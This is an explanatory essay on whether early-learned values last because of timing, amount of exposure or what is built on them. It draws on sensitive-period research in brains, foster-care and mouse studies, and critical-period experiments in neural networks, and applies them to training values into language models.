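# Why early-learned values last: timing, amount of exposure, or what is built on them

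## Three reasons an early-learned value might last

Values people learn in childhood often seem harder to change than those they learn as adults. The psychologist Gordon Allport remarked in 1935 that attitudes formed in childhood or youth often last for life, and Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite later studies in which attitudes persisted for decades. Researchers now ask whether early-learned values also last longer in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers usually train values into a model near the end of its training, and further training can weaken them.

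There are three competing explanations for why an early-learned value lasts. Perhaps the learner was unusually changeable when young. Perhaps starting early simply gave the learner more exposure to the value. Or perhaps so much later learning came to depend on the value that changing it would disturb everything else. Someone who wants a value to last would teach it sooner if the first explanation is right, teach it more if the second is, and make sure the learner builds on it if the third is.

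### Values and durability

A value is a standing tendency to rank some outcomes or actions above others. The ranking matters because almost everyone favours honesty when it requires no sacrifice. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind a widely used theory of basic values, describes a person's values as an ordered system of priorities and holds that trade-offs among competing values guide what people do.

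This definition doesn't require feelings or conscious conviction, so it also applies to a language model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) give models dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. They measure the model's preference by the probability it assigns to each option, and combine many such choices into a ranking of 16 values.

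Durability is how well something learned survives later experience or training that pushes against it. Persistence alone is limited evidence of durability. Erber and colleagues mention civil rights workers whose political attitudes changed little over 20 years, but if those people kept the same friends and read the same newspapers, they had little reason to change their attitudes.

Durability also differs from initial strength, which is how firmly a value shows before anything pushes against it. A teenager just back from a camp that preached honesty may outscore her classmates on a test of it, then lose that lead by Christmas. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) make the distinction precise in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* by measuring a model's performance on some material right after it has learned the material, and again after training on something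 unrelated. Models that perform alike before the unrelated training can differ after it.

Ease of relearning is also separate from durability. The Bjork Lab's *Research* page, from a group of memory psychologists, distinguishes storage strength (how well someone has learned a thing) from retrieval strength (how accessible it is now). An adult who cannot recall the address of a childhood home will still relearn it much faster than a new address. Values might work the same way. If a man starts lying at a dishonest firm but recovers his old scruples within a month of leaving, the value was not durable, but it left something behind that helped him regain it. A single test while he worked at the firm would not detect this.

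### Timing, volume and depth

The timing explanation is that early learning lasts because it happened when the learner was more plastic, meaning that a given experience changed the learner more. A sensitive period is a span in which experience has an unusually large effect. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, uses "critical period" only for sensitive periods whose effects are irreversible. His examples include ducklings, which fix on a parent within a few days of hatching and do not change that preference afterwards.

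Some researchers use "sensitive period" more loosely, for whichever ages leave the most lasting mark. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020) discourage this, and it would not work here because it makes the timing explanation true by definition. High plasticity alone is not enough to make a value last, since a child who changes easily at three should change back easily at four. For the timing explanation to hold, plasticity must fall once the value is in place, or some other process must protect what the child learned while plasticity was high.

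According to the volume explanation, early learning lasts because it comes with more cumulative exposure, meaning all the relevant experience up to the time of testing. Onset, the age at which exposure begins, matters only because starting earlier usually leaves time for more exposure. If so, what people learn from the same number of lessons starting at age 30 should last just as well.

On the depth explanation, early learning lasts because other things the learner knows or does come to depend on it. In *Articulating Babel*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2019) calls the general phenomenon generative entrenchment. A deeply entrenched trait is difficult or impossible to change because so much else relies on it. One of his examples is the two-digit year in old software. Any programmer could have corrected a single instance in minutes, but the repair before 2000 was enormously expensive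 because financial records and other date-sensitive systems assumed two digits.

The measure for this explanation is dependence, meaning how much later-learned abilities suffer when someone removes or alters the earlier representation. Wimsatt's cases are mostly skills and technologies, and it is an open question whether other things come to depend on values in the same way, but they could. For example, an accountant whose friendships, reputation and self-image all depend on her not lying would have a lot to change if she started.

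### One child and the trouble with observing her

In an invented example, Marta's parents teach her honesty from the age of 3. At 30 she joins a firm where colleagues slightly distort the figures and expect her to do the same. She keeps refusing, but her colleague Tom, whose family took no interest in honesty until he was 15, gives in within months.

Marta learned honesty 12 years earlier than Tom, when her values were presumably easier to shape. She has also had 27 years of exposure to it, compared with his 15. And she was already honest when she chose her friends and her profession, while Tom had to fit honesty in among habits he had formed without it. All three explanations predict what happened, so the observation doesn't favour any of them.

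Waiting until Tom has had 27 years of exposure does not fix this, because he is 42 by then and the comparison now mixes exposure with age. Researchers face the same problem in algebraic form when they analyse surveys of values. Families who start early also differ from other families in other ways.

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about why young adults seem to change their attitudes more readily than older people. Young adults may give more weight to new information, or they may only experience more events that would change anyone's attitudes. The study *Opening "Openness to Change"* uses the Watergate scandal to hold exposure constant, so that any remaining difference between the age groups reflects the weight that young people give to new information.

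### Three cases where the explanations disagree

Separating the three explanations requires learners for whom learning a value early, being exposed to it a lot and building a lot on it do not go together. Three imagined cases describe such learners. The comparison works only if the learners start out holding their values equally firmly and then face equal pressure.

In the case of brief early exposure, a girl lives from age 3 to 5 with a grandmother who prizes honesty above everything, then moves to a home where nobody mentions it. In the case of heavy late exposure, a man grows up among casual liars and at 25 joins a religious order that drills honesty into him daily for ten years. In the case of the isolated value, a boy learns from age 3 to finish his plate and never waste food. At three meals a day, he has had more than 16,000 lessons by age 18, yet hardly anything else in his life depends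 on this value.

| Case | Timing explanation | Volume explanation | Depth explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief early exposure that stops | The value lasts | The value gives way | It gives way, unless she built on it before the teaching stopped |
| Heavy exposure that starts late | The value gives way | The value lasts | It lasts only as far as his later habits and commitments rest on it |
| Early value on which little else depends | The value lasts | It lasts, because the exposure was large | The value gives way |

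These predictions are matters of degree, and defenders of each explanation can explain away a bad result. If the girl's honesty fades, a defender of timing can reply that the sensitive period for honesty comes at seven. If the boy keeps clearing his plate against his doctor's advice, a defender of depth can look for something that depended on the habit after all. The cases are informative only if someone specifies the sensitive period, counts the exposure and measures how much depends on each value before seeing who gives it up.

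The explanations can also be true together, and one can cause another. Knudsen writes that learning in sensitive periods "lays the foundation for future learning", and that later changes in a neural circuit stay within constraints set by early experience. He also notes that circuits for basic processing tend to settle before the circuits that use their output. In this account, early timing causes depth. Volume can also cause depth. In Wimsatt's account, learners must practise a skill until it is nearly automatic before they can use it as part of more complex ones.

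Exposure may itself end the sensitive period. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) contrasts two accounts of why language learning gets harder with age: either genes determine the decline in plasticity, or learning a language causes it. If the second account is right, a learner who has had very little exposure to language should remain plastic for longer than age alone would suggest.

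We can separate these factors by testing whether each one still has an effect when the others are held constant. If early-learned values last only because more is built on them, then a value learned late should last just as well once the learner has built enough on it, and an early value unconnected to anything else should have no advantage.

### How a language model learns, and in what order

Nobody can hold the other factors constant for long in people, but researchers can come much closer with artificial neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these networks pass information through layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. When a network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance.

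A language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Facts, grammar and any tendency to prefer honest answers are all stored in the same weights, which is why later training on one thing can damage another.

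Training happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses general text. Midtraining is the last part of base-model training and usually uses selected data. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant, and post-training turns it into one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether by the developer during post-training or by a customer later.

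*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for an openly published model family. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further stage taught the model to handle long documents. In post-training, the model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a correctness check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, about 0.7% of the tokens the model trained on.

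The borders between training stages are less clear than their names suggest. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition. Everything between pretraining and post-training makes up about 2.5 percent of base training for Olmo 3, but more than a quarter for SmolLM3, another open model. Olmo 3's midtraining data also included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for post-training. So "late" can mean quite different things in different experiments.

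According to Minder and colleagues, models typically acquire the assistant's identity and values only in post-training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that this order is a historical accident, because early models were so limited that developers worked on capability first and added value training once the models had become powerful. *Formal Raising* (2026) restates that nothing in the concept of a language model requires capabilities to come before values.

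Unlike Marta's values, then, an assistant's values come late, take up a small share of the data, and have little later learning built on them. All three explanations predict that such values will be fragile, so finding that they are wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Putting value-related text into pretraining does not by itself separate timing from volume, because it may increase the total amount a model sees as well as starting exposure earlier. Feng and colleagues note this about their own experiments, so they fix the total and vary only how they divide it between stages. An experiment in which models see the same amount of the same data at different stages is a data-matched comparison. It separates timing from volume but not from depth, since more learning also follows whatever a model sees earlier.

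### Where the comparison with childhood holds

Aydin and colleagues suggest bringing up a model "much like a child", with values part of its education from the first token. They are wary of relying on human intuitions about machines, but point out that humans are the only known example of aligning an organism with general intelligence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses analogies with human development more modestly, as a source of hypotheses about how models learn.

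Language models learn very differently from children. Most children hear no more than 100 million words by age 12, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), and Olmo 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. A child who lies may also see that her father is disappointed and have to explain herself, whereas a model in pretraining is corrected after each token, without any conversation. And a model has no maturing body, so any loss of plasticity must come from what it has already learned or from the training schedule its engineers chose.

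The comparison between children and language models is weakest on the order of learning, which matters most for questions about early learning. A child meets simple things before hard ones, but developers usually shuffle pretraining text at random, as Aydin and colleagues note, so the first billion tokens contain the same mixture as the last. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* (2025) raises the possibility that where models in existing studies seem to pass through childlike stages, the order of their training data produced those stages. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), even a close match between a model's learning curve and a child's would be only a correlation. The paper recommends changing the training regime or the order of the data and checking whether development shifts as a theory predicts. Such an experiment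 can show that timing, volume or depth is enough to make learning last in a neural network, but only evidence about people can show whether the same factor kept Marta honest.

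## Timing: sensitive periods in the brain and in social learning

The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, is highly plastic early on and protected from change afterwards, as the timing explanation requires. Biologists have worked out how this sensitive period opens and closes, and they can reopen it in adult animals.

### One eye closed

Signals from the two eyes first meet on individual neurons in the primary visual cortex. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* describes the eyes as competing there, with each eye's share of the cortex reflecting how much input it supplied. In adults, according to *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, neurons that respond more strongly to one eye alternate in stripes with neurons that respond more strongly to the other. Neuroscientists call this division ocular dominance.

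In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye shut in young cats and found that the cortex shifted towards responding to the open eye. The shift can be permanent. BrainFacts' *Critical Periods in Early Life* (2012), a short guide for general readers, describes a monkey that had one eyelid closed from birth to six months. It never recovered useful vision in that eye, because the eye had lost its working connections to the cortex.

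The early learning is durable as well as strong at first. After the closed eyelid opens, the eye that was open all along stays dominant, even though everything the monkey sees with both eyes works against that dominance. The review *Autism* reports that in humans, abnormal input to one eye in infancy causes permanent loss of sharpness unless doctors correct it during childhood, while the same disturbance in an adult does far less harm or none.

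This comparison between infants and adults does not rule out amount of exposure as the explanation. An adult who loses the use of one eye for six months already has decades of two-eyed vision, while those six months were the infant monkey's entire visual experience. Separating the effect of timing from that of exposure requires changing an animal's plasticity without changing its age or experience. Researchers have done this by both increasing and decreasing plasticity.

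### What opens the period and what closes it

Rodents become sensitive to the closing of one eye about 20 days after birth, roughly a week after their eyes open. *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* links this onset to the maturing of inhibitory cells, which reduce the activity of neighbouring neurons by releasing a chemical called GABA. One type, the parvalbumin cell, adjusts how strongly its neighbours respond and reacts to an imbalance between the eyes. Until these cells mature, an imbalance does not trigger rewiring.

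The evidence for this comes from interventions. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* describes mice in which researchers disrupted a gene for making GABA. Closing one eye did not shift ocular dominance in these mice, but it did after they were treated with benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA. Other molecules bring the period forward by making parvalbumin cells mature sooner, and in mice that lack one of these, a protein called Otx2, the period fails to open. So whether the period opens depends on the state of the inhibitory cells, and an animal's age is only a rough guide to that state.

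The period closes when the brain begins to suppress plasticity. As it ends, dense meshes of proteins and sugars called perineuronal nets form around neurons, including the parvalbumin cells. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists these nets among several molecular "brakes". Others include signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and a protein called Lynx1 that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition.

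### What reopening shows

If a brake holds plasticity down, removing the brake should restore it. The enzyme chondroitinase ABC breaks down perineuronal nets, and in adult animals given this enzyme, closing one eye can again change ocular dominance. Removing other brakes can have the same effect.

An adult animal whose nets have been dissolved differs from an untreated animal of the same age only in lacking the nets that limit plasticity. It has had as much visual experience, and the rest of its brain depends on the visual cortex just as much. If early visual wiring lasted only because of accumulated exposure, or only because later abilities depended on it, dissolving the nets would make no difference. In this circuit, therefore, a loss of plasticity helps keep early learning in place, in addition to whatever the amount of exposure and the later abilities built on it contribute.

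What is built on early learning may still explain why the brakes on plasticity exist. Knudsen points out that basic circuits settle first, and *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* adds that higher functions such as language may need the sensitive periods of lower functions to come in the right order. A brain that kept redrawing its visual maps might keep disturbing everything that relies on them. If so, the brakes make early learning last, and they evolved because later functions depend on that learning.

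The evidence in people is less direct. *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence* describes a study by Pant and colleagues in which the visual cortex responded to spoken sentences in people born blind and, more weakly, in people who lost their sight as adults. Only the people born blind showed a response that varied with the complexity of the grammar. Early blindness apparently lets the visual cortex take on a different function. But people born blind have usually also been blind for longer, so the effects of timing and amount of exposure are again hard to separate.

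Vision is also very different from values. Some other sensitive periods look more relevant because they determine which of several possible things an animal learns. Knudsen's ducklings learn to follow a particular parent, and a young songbird learns a particular courtship song. *Autism* lists both kinds of learning among those with a critical or sensitive period, along with fear extinction, which is learning that a once-threatening signal is now safe. If birds have a sensitive period for learning whom to follow, children might have one for learning how to treat other people.

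### Foster care by lottery in Bucharest

Infants in large institutions lack the attention from a few familiar adults that most infants get all day. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes homes with many children per caregiver, rigid schedules and long periods in which children are left alone. Such children often do badly later, but they might have done badly anyway because of whatever led their families to give them up. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project addressed this problem by assigning children to foster care at random.

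The project began in April 2001 with 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* gives their ages as 6 to 31 months, with an average of 22. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign half the children to foster families that the project had found and trained, and half to care as usual. The comparison group was another 72 children who had always lived with their own families. The researchers did not interfere if a child in the care-as-usual group later left the institution, and many did.

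The trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* records further assessments at 8, 12 and 16 years. The effects of foster care lasted into adolescence. The 12-year follow-up reports that brain activity normalized among children placed in foster care. At 16, the young people assigned to foster care were less irritable than those assigned to care as usual, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. However, the review *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* found some risk of bias in all six of the project's reports that it examined, and only 89 of the 136 children took part in a language test at about 18.

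Because the researchers assigned children at random, foster care is the most likely cause of these differences. It is much harder to tell whether age at placement mattered, because that depended on how old each child happened to be when the project reached her. The children had lived in institutions since early infancy, so their age at placement was almost the same as the length of their deprivation. A child who moved at 28 months had been deprived for about 18 months longer than one who moved at 10 months.

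That makes any cutoff in age at placement ambiguous. BrainFacts states that cognitive recovery from social deprivation is greatest early in life. Both the timing and volume explanations predict this, the latter because children who leave early have had less deprivation to recover from. Even a sharp drop in recovery after a certain age could mean that harm sets in once total deprivation passes some threshold. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* also concludes that it is difficult to tell timing from duration in studies of institutional care. A clean test would need children who entered institutions at different ages and stayed equally long.

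The irritability study examined age at placement and the share of life spent in institutions as separate influences. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that this share ranged from 4 to 100 percent by about age 12, so the children differed widely in exposure even within the groups. But nobody assigned those differences at random, and children who moved to a family sooner may also have been healthier or easier to place.

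A benefit that lasts to 16 also need not be durable. Many of these teenagers were presumably still living in families, and a calmer temper at 16 may be partly due to the home they had then. The results do show that the first two years had not fixed everything, because foster care still helped even though the average child was almost two when the project began. In Knudsen's terms, that points to at most a sensitive period for these outcomes, not a critical one.

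### Social reward in mice

Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University looked for a sensitive period in social learning by giving mice of different ages the same training. Each mouse first explores a box with two unfamiliar kinds of bedding. It then spends 24 hours with its cage mates on one kind and 24 hours alone on the other. Finally, it returns to the box for 30 minutes and can move freely between the two. If it spends more time on the bedding it shared with its cage mates than it did at first, it has learned to link that bedding with company.

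In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA* (2019), Nardou, Lewis and colleagues ran this test on male mice at 14 ages from 21 to 112 days, using each mouse only once. The learned preference was strongest at day 42, around sexual maturity, and had disappeared by day 98. Adult mice still learned as readily as adolescents to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they had not simply become poor learners.

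The team then gave 96-day-old mice a single dose of MDMA (ecstasy). Two days later, those mice learned the social preference, while mice injected with salt water did not. The effect appeared within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Mice that spent the hours after the injection alone did not show the effect.

The researchers traced the change to the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The hormone oxytocin weakens certain connections between neurons there, and this effect was much weaker at 90 days of age than at 40. MDMA restored the effect in adults, but it did not reopen the sensitive period when given with a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors. As with perineuronal nets, the treated and untreated adults had lived equally long in similar cages and differed only in plasticity.

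The laboratory obtained the same result with four more drugs, in groups of 9 to 18 male mice (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023, *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*). Drugs with longer-lasting effects in people tended to keep the period open longer in mice.

| Drug | Latest test at which adult mice still learned | First test at which they no longer did | Length of the drug experience in people |
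|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 48 hours | 1 week | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Psilocybin | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| MDMA | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| LSD | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 to 10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 4 weeks | Not reached | 36 to 72 hours |

Some of the genes whose activity differed between open and closed states help build or remodel the material between cells, which includes perineuronal nets. Nardou and colleagues therefore suggest that psychedelics could be a "master key" for many critical periods, but this is still speculation. Age also affects this kind of learning less than the terms "open" and "closed" imply, since the curve the team fitted to the 2019 data accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation between mice.

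The bedding test also provides little evidence about whether a preference learned at day 42 lasts, because the mice chose immediately after training. The experiments show that adolescents acquire a preference that adults do not. To test whether it lasts, a researcher could train adolescent mice and drug-treated adults until their preferences were equally strong, then pair the favoured bedding with isolation and see which group gave up the preference first.

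### Do the mouse results hold up?

In *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior* (Lu, White and colleagues, 2025), five laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area tried to reproduce part of this work. Three found the age difference, and its size almost exactly matched the original. Mice aged 34 to 41 days learned to prefer the social side of the box, but mice aged 88 to 106 days did not. In the other two, even the young mice did not reliably learn this preference.

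The three successful laboratories then gave psilocybin to adult mice, and none of them reopened the period. Lu and colleagues used 2 milligrams per kilogram, more than six times the dose in the original Johns Hopkins study, and trained the mice in one-hour sessions instead of whole days. The delay between drug and training is unlikely to explain the different result, because training took place five to seven days after the dose, well within the two weeks for which Nardou and colleagues found the period open.

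Some researchers blame the tests. In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem*, the neuroscientist Rosemary Bagot says standard behavioural tests for rodents are too blunt to detect subtle changes, yet sensitive to factors such as who handles the animal. These flaws could explain why an effect failed to appear, but sensitivity to the handler can also produce a false effect, so the objection weakens the original finding as well.

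*Mu-opioid receptor-dependent changes in social reward across adolescence in mice* (Harda, Klimczak and colleagues, 2023) challenges the age curve. The Kraków laboratory tested male mice with the siblings they had grown up with. After training, mice aged about 33 and 42 days spent 250 to 300 seconds longer on the social bedding than before, while mice aged 39 days spent only about 130 seconds longer. The researchers compare this dip to a finding that boys of 12 to 14 feel worse in their family's company than boys of 10 or 16. If the parallel holds, adolescent mice may still enjoy company in general but enjoy their siblings' company less.

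*Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* (Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, compared adolescents with adults of both sexes. Adolescents formed weaker preferences for places they associated with company or tasty food. Across the three rewards tested, including cocaine, average preferences were low even in mice about 43 days old, almost exactly the age at which the Johns Hopkins curve peaks.

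The Kraków laboratory trained its mice for six days, while the Johns Hopkins laboratory trained its mice for two. Adults might learn the same association as adolescents but need more training, in which case extra exposure can make up for lower plasticity. The Kraków mice were also littermates, which may matter just as much. Testing both training schedules at both ages, with the same kind of companions, would show which difference matters.

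### Adolescence as a second sensitive period

Many researchers think human adolescence is a sensitive period for social learning, after an earlier one in infancy. *The connecting brain in context* calls adolescence "a critical period of social reorientation", when young people respond more strongly to social signals and meet a wider range of people. *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* describes only a possible sensitive period for social cognition, the ability to work out what others think and feel. According to the same paper, peers' judgements affect how people see themselves more at this age than at any other.

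The description of adolescence as a time of both stronger responses and wider contact combines two of the rival explanations, since stronger responses would support timing and wider contact means more exposure. A 14-year-old who takes on her friends' outlook may be more impressionable than her mother, or she may just spend more time with friends. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give teenagers and adults the same amount of the same social feedback, then check years later whose views had stayed changed.

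There is good reason to think that adolescents are especially responsive to other people. There is much less evidence that what they learn from others lasts especially long. The mouse studies do not add any, because they do not test how long learning lasts, and their results conflict on how sensitivity changes with age.

A sensitive period in adolescence would also complicate the case for starting early. If plasticity rises again at 13, a value learned at 3 goes through a second period when it can easily change. Marta's honesty might then owe more to the friends she had at 14 than to what her parents taught her at 3. Similarly, the impressionable-years hypothesis holds that political attitudes form mainly in late adolescence and early adulthood, well after early childhood.

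### From social reward to values

Even if the findings on mice and institutions were beyond dispute, they would support the timing explanation for values only indirectly. A mouse in the bedding test learns where it had company. A person who values honesty, however, is often tempted to be dishonest to win the approval of the people around her. High sensitivity to social reward could therefore help a value take hold or weaken it. A teenager who craves acceptance will learn to be honest or to shoplift depending on what her friends do.

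The Bucharest study has a different limitation. It compares children who had responsive care with children who had little of it, so it can show that young children need such care, much as the visual cortex needs light. But most children hear plenty about right and wrong, and the question about values is which of several teachings will last, which a deprivation experiment does not address. Birdsong is a better model, since the bird learns one song when it could have learned another. But a song does not compete with a bird's other aims the way honesty competes with wanting to be liked.

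Different brain systems also mature at very different times. According to BrainFacts, the frontal lobes, which support judgement and impulse control, finish maturing in the early twenties. If values depend on these late-maturing systems, any sensitive period for values might last until then. Marta at 3 and Tom at 15 would both have learned honesty during that period, so timing would not explain why only Marta kept it.

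Recent work has come closer to studying values. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* asks whether the start of adolescence is a window for learning to help others. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, a 2025 study from the Bucharest project, is about what teenagers know about turning to a caregiver for support. The 2026 study *Implicitly tuned* examines how social feedback affects what adolescents learn without noticing. All of these are plausibly part of moral development, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study measures a moral or political value and then tests whether people who learned it younger keep it longer under equal pressure.

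The brake experiments suggest a more direct test of whether timing keeps an adult's values in place. If it does, restoring her plasticity should make those values easier to change, even though her past exposure and everything she has built on them stay the same. Psychedelic drugs would be the obvious tool if they reopened social learning in people, but after the Bay Area results, researchers would first need to show that they do so reliably in mice.

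## Timing: early training periods in artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks do not mature biologically, so any sensitive period they show must come from learning itself or from the training schedule. The schedule includes the learning rate, a number that sets how far each mistake shifts the weights, which is a network's closest equivalent to adjustable plasticity. Engineers usually start it high and lower it during training, so the schedule itself makes many networks harder to change over time.

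### A cataract for a network

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract that is removed in childhood. They trained neural networks to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten categories. At first, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained the networks on clear photographs for 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. A comparison network trained on clear photographs for 160 epochs from the start, so it had the same amount of clear training as the others.

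If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the 160 clear epochs did not repair the damage. In the worst cases, the network's final error rate was three times that of the comparison network.

A longer blur also ends later, so this design doesn't separate the effect of length from that of timing. The researchers therefore fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The harm was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was improving fastest, and a blur that began much later did little or no harm. The amount of blur was the same each time, so order matters. But a network whose images are blurred late in training has already learned to use fine detail, and it can return to what it learned when the blur ends.

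Two other disturbances did no lasting harm. The researchers turned the photographs upside down, or shuffled the category labels so that the network learned the wrong name for each kind of object. Once they corrected either problem, the network soon caught up. Replacing the photographs with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Noise contains no information about the photographs, so it should have done more harm than blur if the only problem were lost practice. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that blurred photographs falsely teach the network that images have no fine structure.

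Of these disturbances, shuffling the labels is probably the most like a change of values. Someone who stops being honest still recognises a lie but responds to it differently. Likewise, a network with shuffled labels can keep most of what it has learned about recognising objects and change only the label it gives each one. If values work like this, the critical period that Achille and colleagues found would do little to protect them.

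### What changes inside the network

To see what was happening inside the network, Achille and colleagues tracked its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's answers are to small changes in its weights. If nudging a weight barely alters the probability of each answer, that weight has little Fisher information. For weights w, photographs x and answers y drawn from the network's own predictions, the total over all the weights is:

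tr(F) = E[ ‖∇w log p_w(y | x)‖² ]

This is the average squared slope of an answer's log-probability as the weights change.

During normal training, total Fisher information rose steeply while the network was improving fast, then fell when accuracy was rising only slowly. The researchers interpret the fall as the network discarding redundant connections, much as a developing brain prunes synapses. The harm done by briefly blurring the images followed nearly the same curve, highest when Fisher information was high and low after it had dropped.

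Blur also changed which layers the network depended on. With clear photographs, it came to depend mostly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, it depended on the upper layers, which respond to an image's overall shape, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped after the photographs became clear. When the researchers removed the blur sooner, the network partly reorganised itself.

The similarity between the two curves does not establish that falling Fisher information ends the critical period. Weights with little Fisher information can change without much effect on the network's answers, so a low total does not by itself keep the weights from changing. Achille and colleagues suggest that training takes a network through a narrow bottleneck into a broad valley of workable solutions, and that a network that has already entered the wrong valley gets stuck there.

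### Two pathways competing for the same work

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the same effect in a system simple enough to analyse with equations. A deep linear network has several layers, but each one only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The researchers gave their network two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs together. They kept the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate could not cause any loss of plasticity.

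Suppose the network has to learn a feature of strength S. In the simplest case, every layer of pathway A has the same weight a, every layer of pathway B has the same weight b, and both pathways have D layers. The pathways then contribute a^D and b^D, and A's weight grows at a rate proportional to:

a^(D−1) × (S − a^D − b^D)

The term in brackets is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. Both pathways learn from this remainder, so learning stops for both when one of them covers the whole feature. The term in front makes the stronger pathway grow faster, especially in deeper networks. If a is twice b, A's weight grows twice as fast as B's in a two-layer network and eight times as fast in a four-layer one.

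Blocking pathway B early therefore gives A a lead that B never makes up. In a network with four layers per pathway, A learned every feature when the researchers blocked B for the first 150 epochs. When they blocked B for 150 epochs starting at epoch 400, A took over only the features that the network had not yet learned. Blocking B from epoch 750 made almost no difference.

The late pathway, B, could still learn, however. In another simulation, the researchers blocked B early and also made A permanently unable to represent one feature. Once unblocked, B learned only that feature. This matches a classic experiment in which an animal's deprived eye took over only the part of the visual field where the other eye had been damaged. Pathway B had stayed inactive in the earlier simulation because A had already learned what the task required. In both simulations the whole network ended up giving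 the right answers, so the permanent effect was on which pathway produced them.

Kleinman and colleagues studied lasting errors with a different task, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of numbers. They trained it first on a table with ten underlying patterns and then on one with five. When the network was given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, long training on the first table made it worse at completing the second, and this effect was larger with three layers than with two. When it was given 3,000 or more, training on the first table had no lasting effect. Early training had a lasting effect only when the later data were limited enough to fit several answers. For values, this suggests that an early lesson would matter most in situations that later training hardly covers.

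### Words learned early and words learned late

Psychologists had simulated early advantages in networks well before this work, to explain why adults recognise and say words faster if they learned them young. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, trained a network on one set of patterns, then added a second set while continuing to train on the first. The early patterns kept their advantage. According to Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, this held even when the late patterns had appeared far more often overall, so the amount of exposure cannot explain it.

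Early training has an advantage in these networks because the training algorithm scales its corrections by a(1 − a), where a is a unit's activation, between 0 and 1. Most units in a new network have activations near 0.5, where this factor is 0.25. Learning pushes them towards 0 or 1, and at 0.95 the factor is less than 0.05, so the same error produces about a fifth of the correction. The network therefore loses plasticity as a result of learning, even though the learning rate stays the same. This is a small-scale version of the idea that learning a language ends the sensitive period for language.

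Zevin and Seidenberg asked whether the same thing happens when a network learns to read English. They trained one on 2,891 one-syllable words. Some words appeared often at first and then rarely, while others did the reverse. By the end, the words in each group had appeared just under 200 times each on average. The network did slightly better on the early words at first, but by the end both groups had exactly the same average error. The result was similar for oddly spelled words such as "beige" and "phlegm".

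Two smaller simulations showed why, using the same 68 words and differing only in how the researchers divided them into early and late lists. In one, the lists had no letters or sounds in common in the same position, and the early words finished with an average error of 0.74, compared with 1.13 for the late words. In the other, the lists overlapped and the early words had no lasting advantage. The overlap also helped the network learn the late words faster. It needed about 52 presentations of each late word to get it right, compared with about 270 without the overlap.

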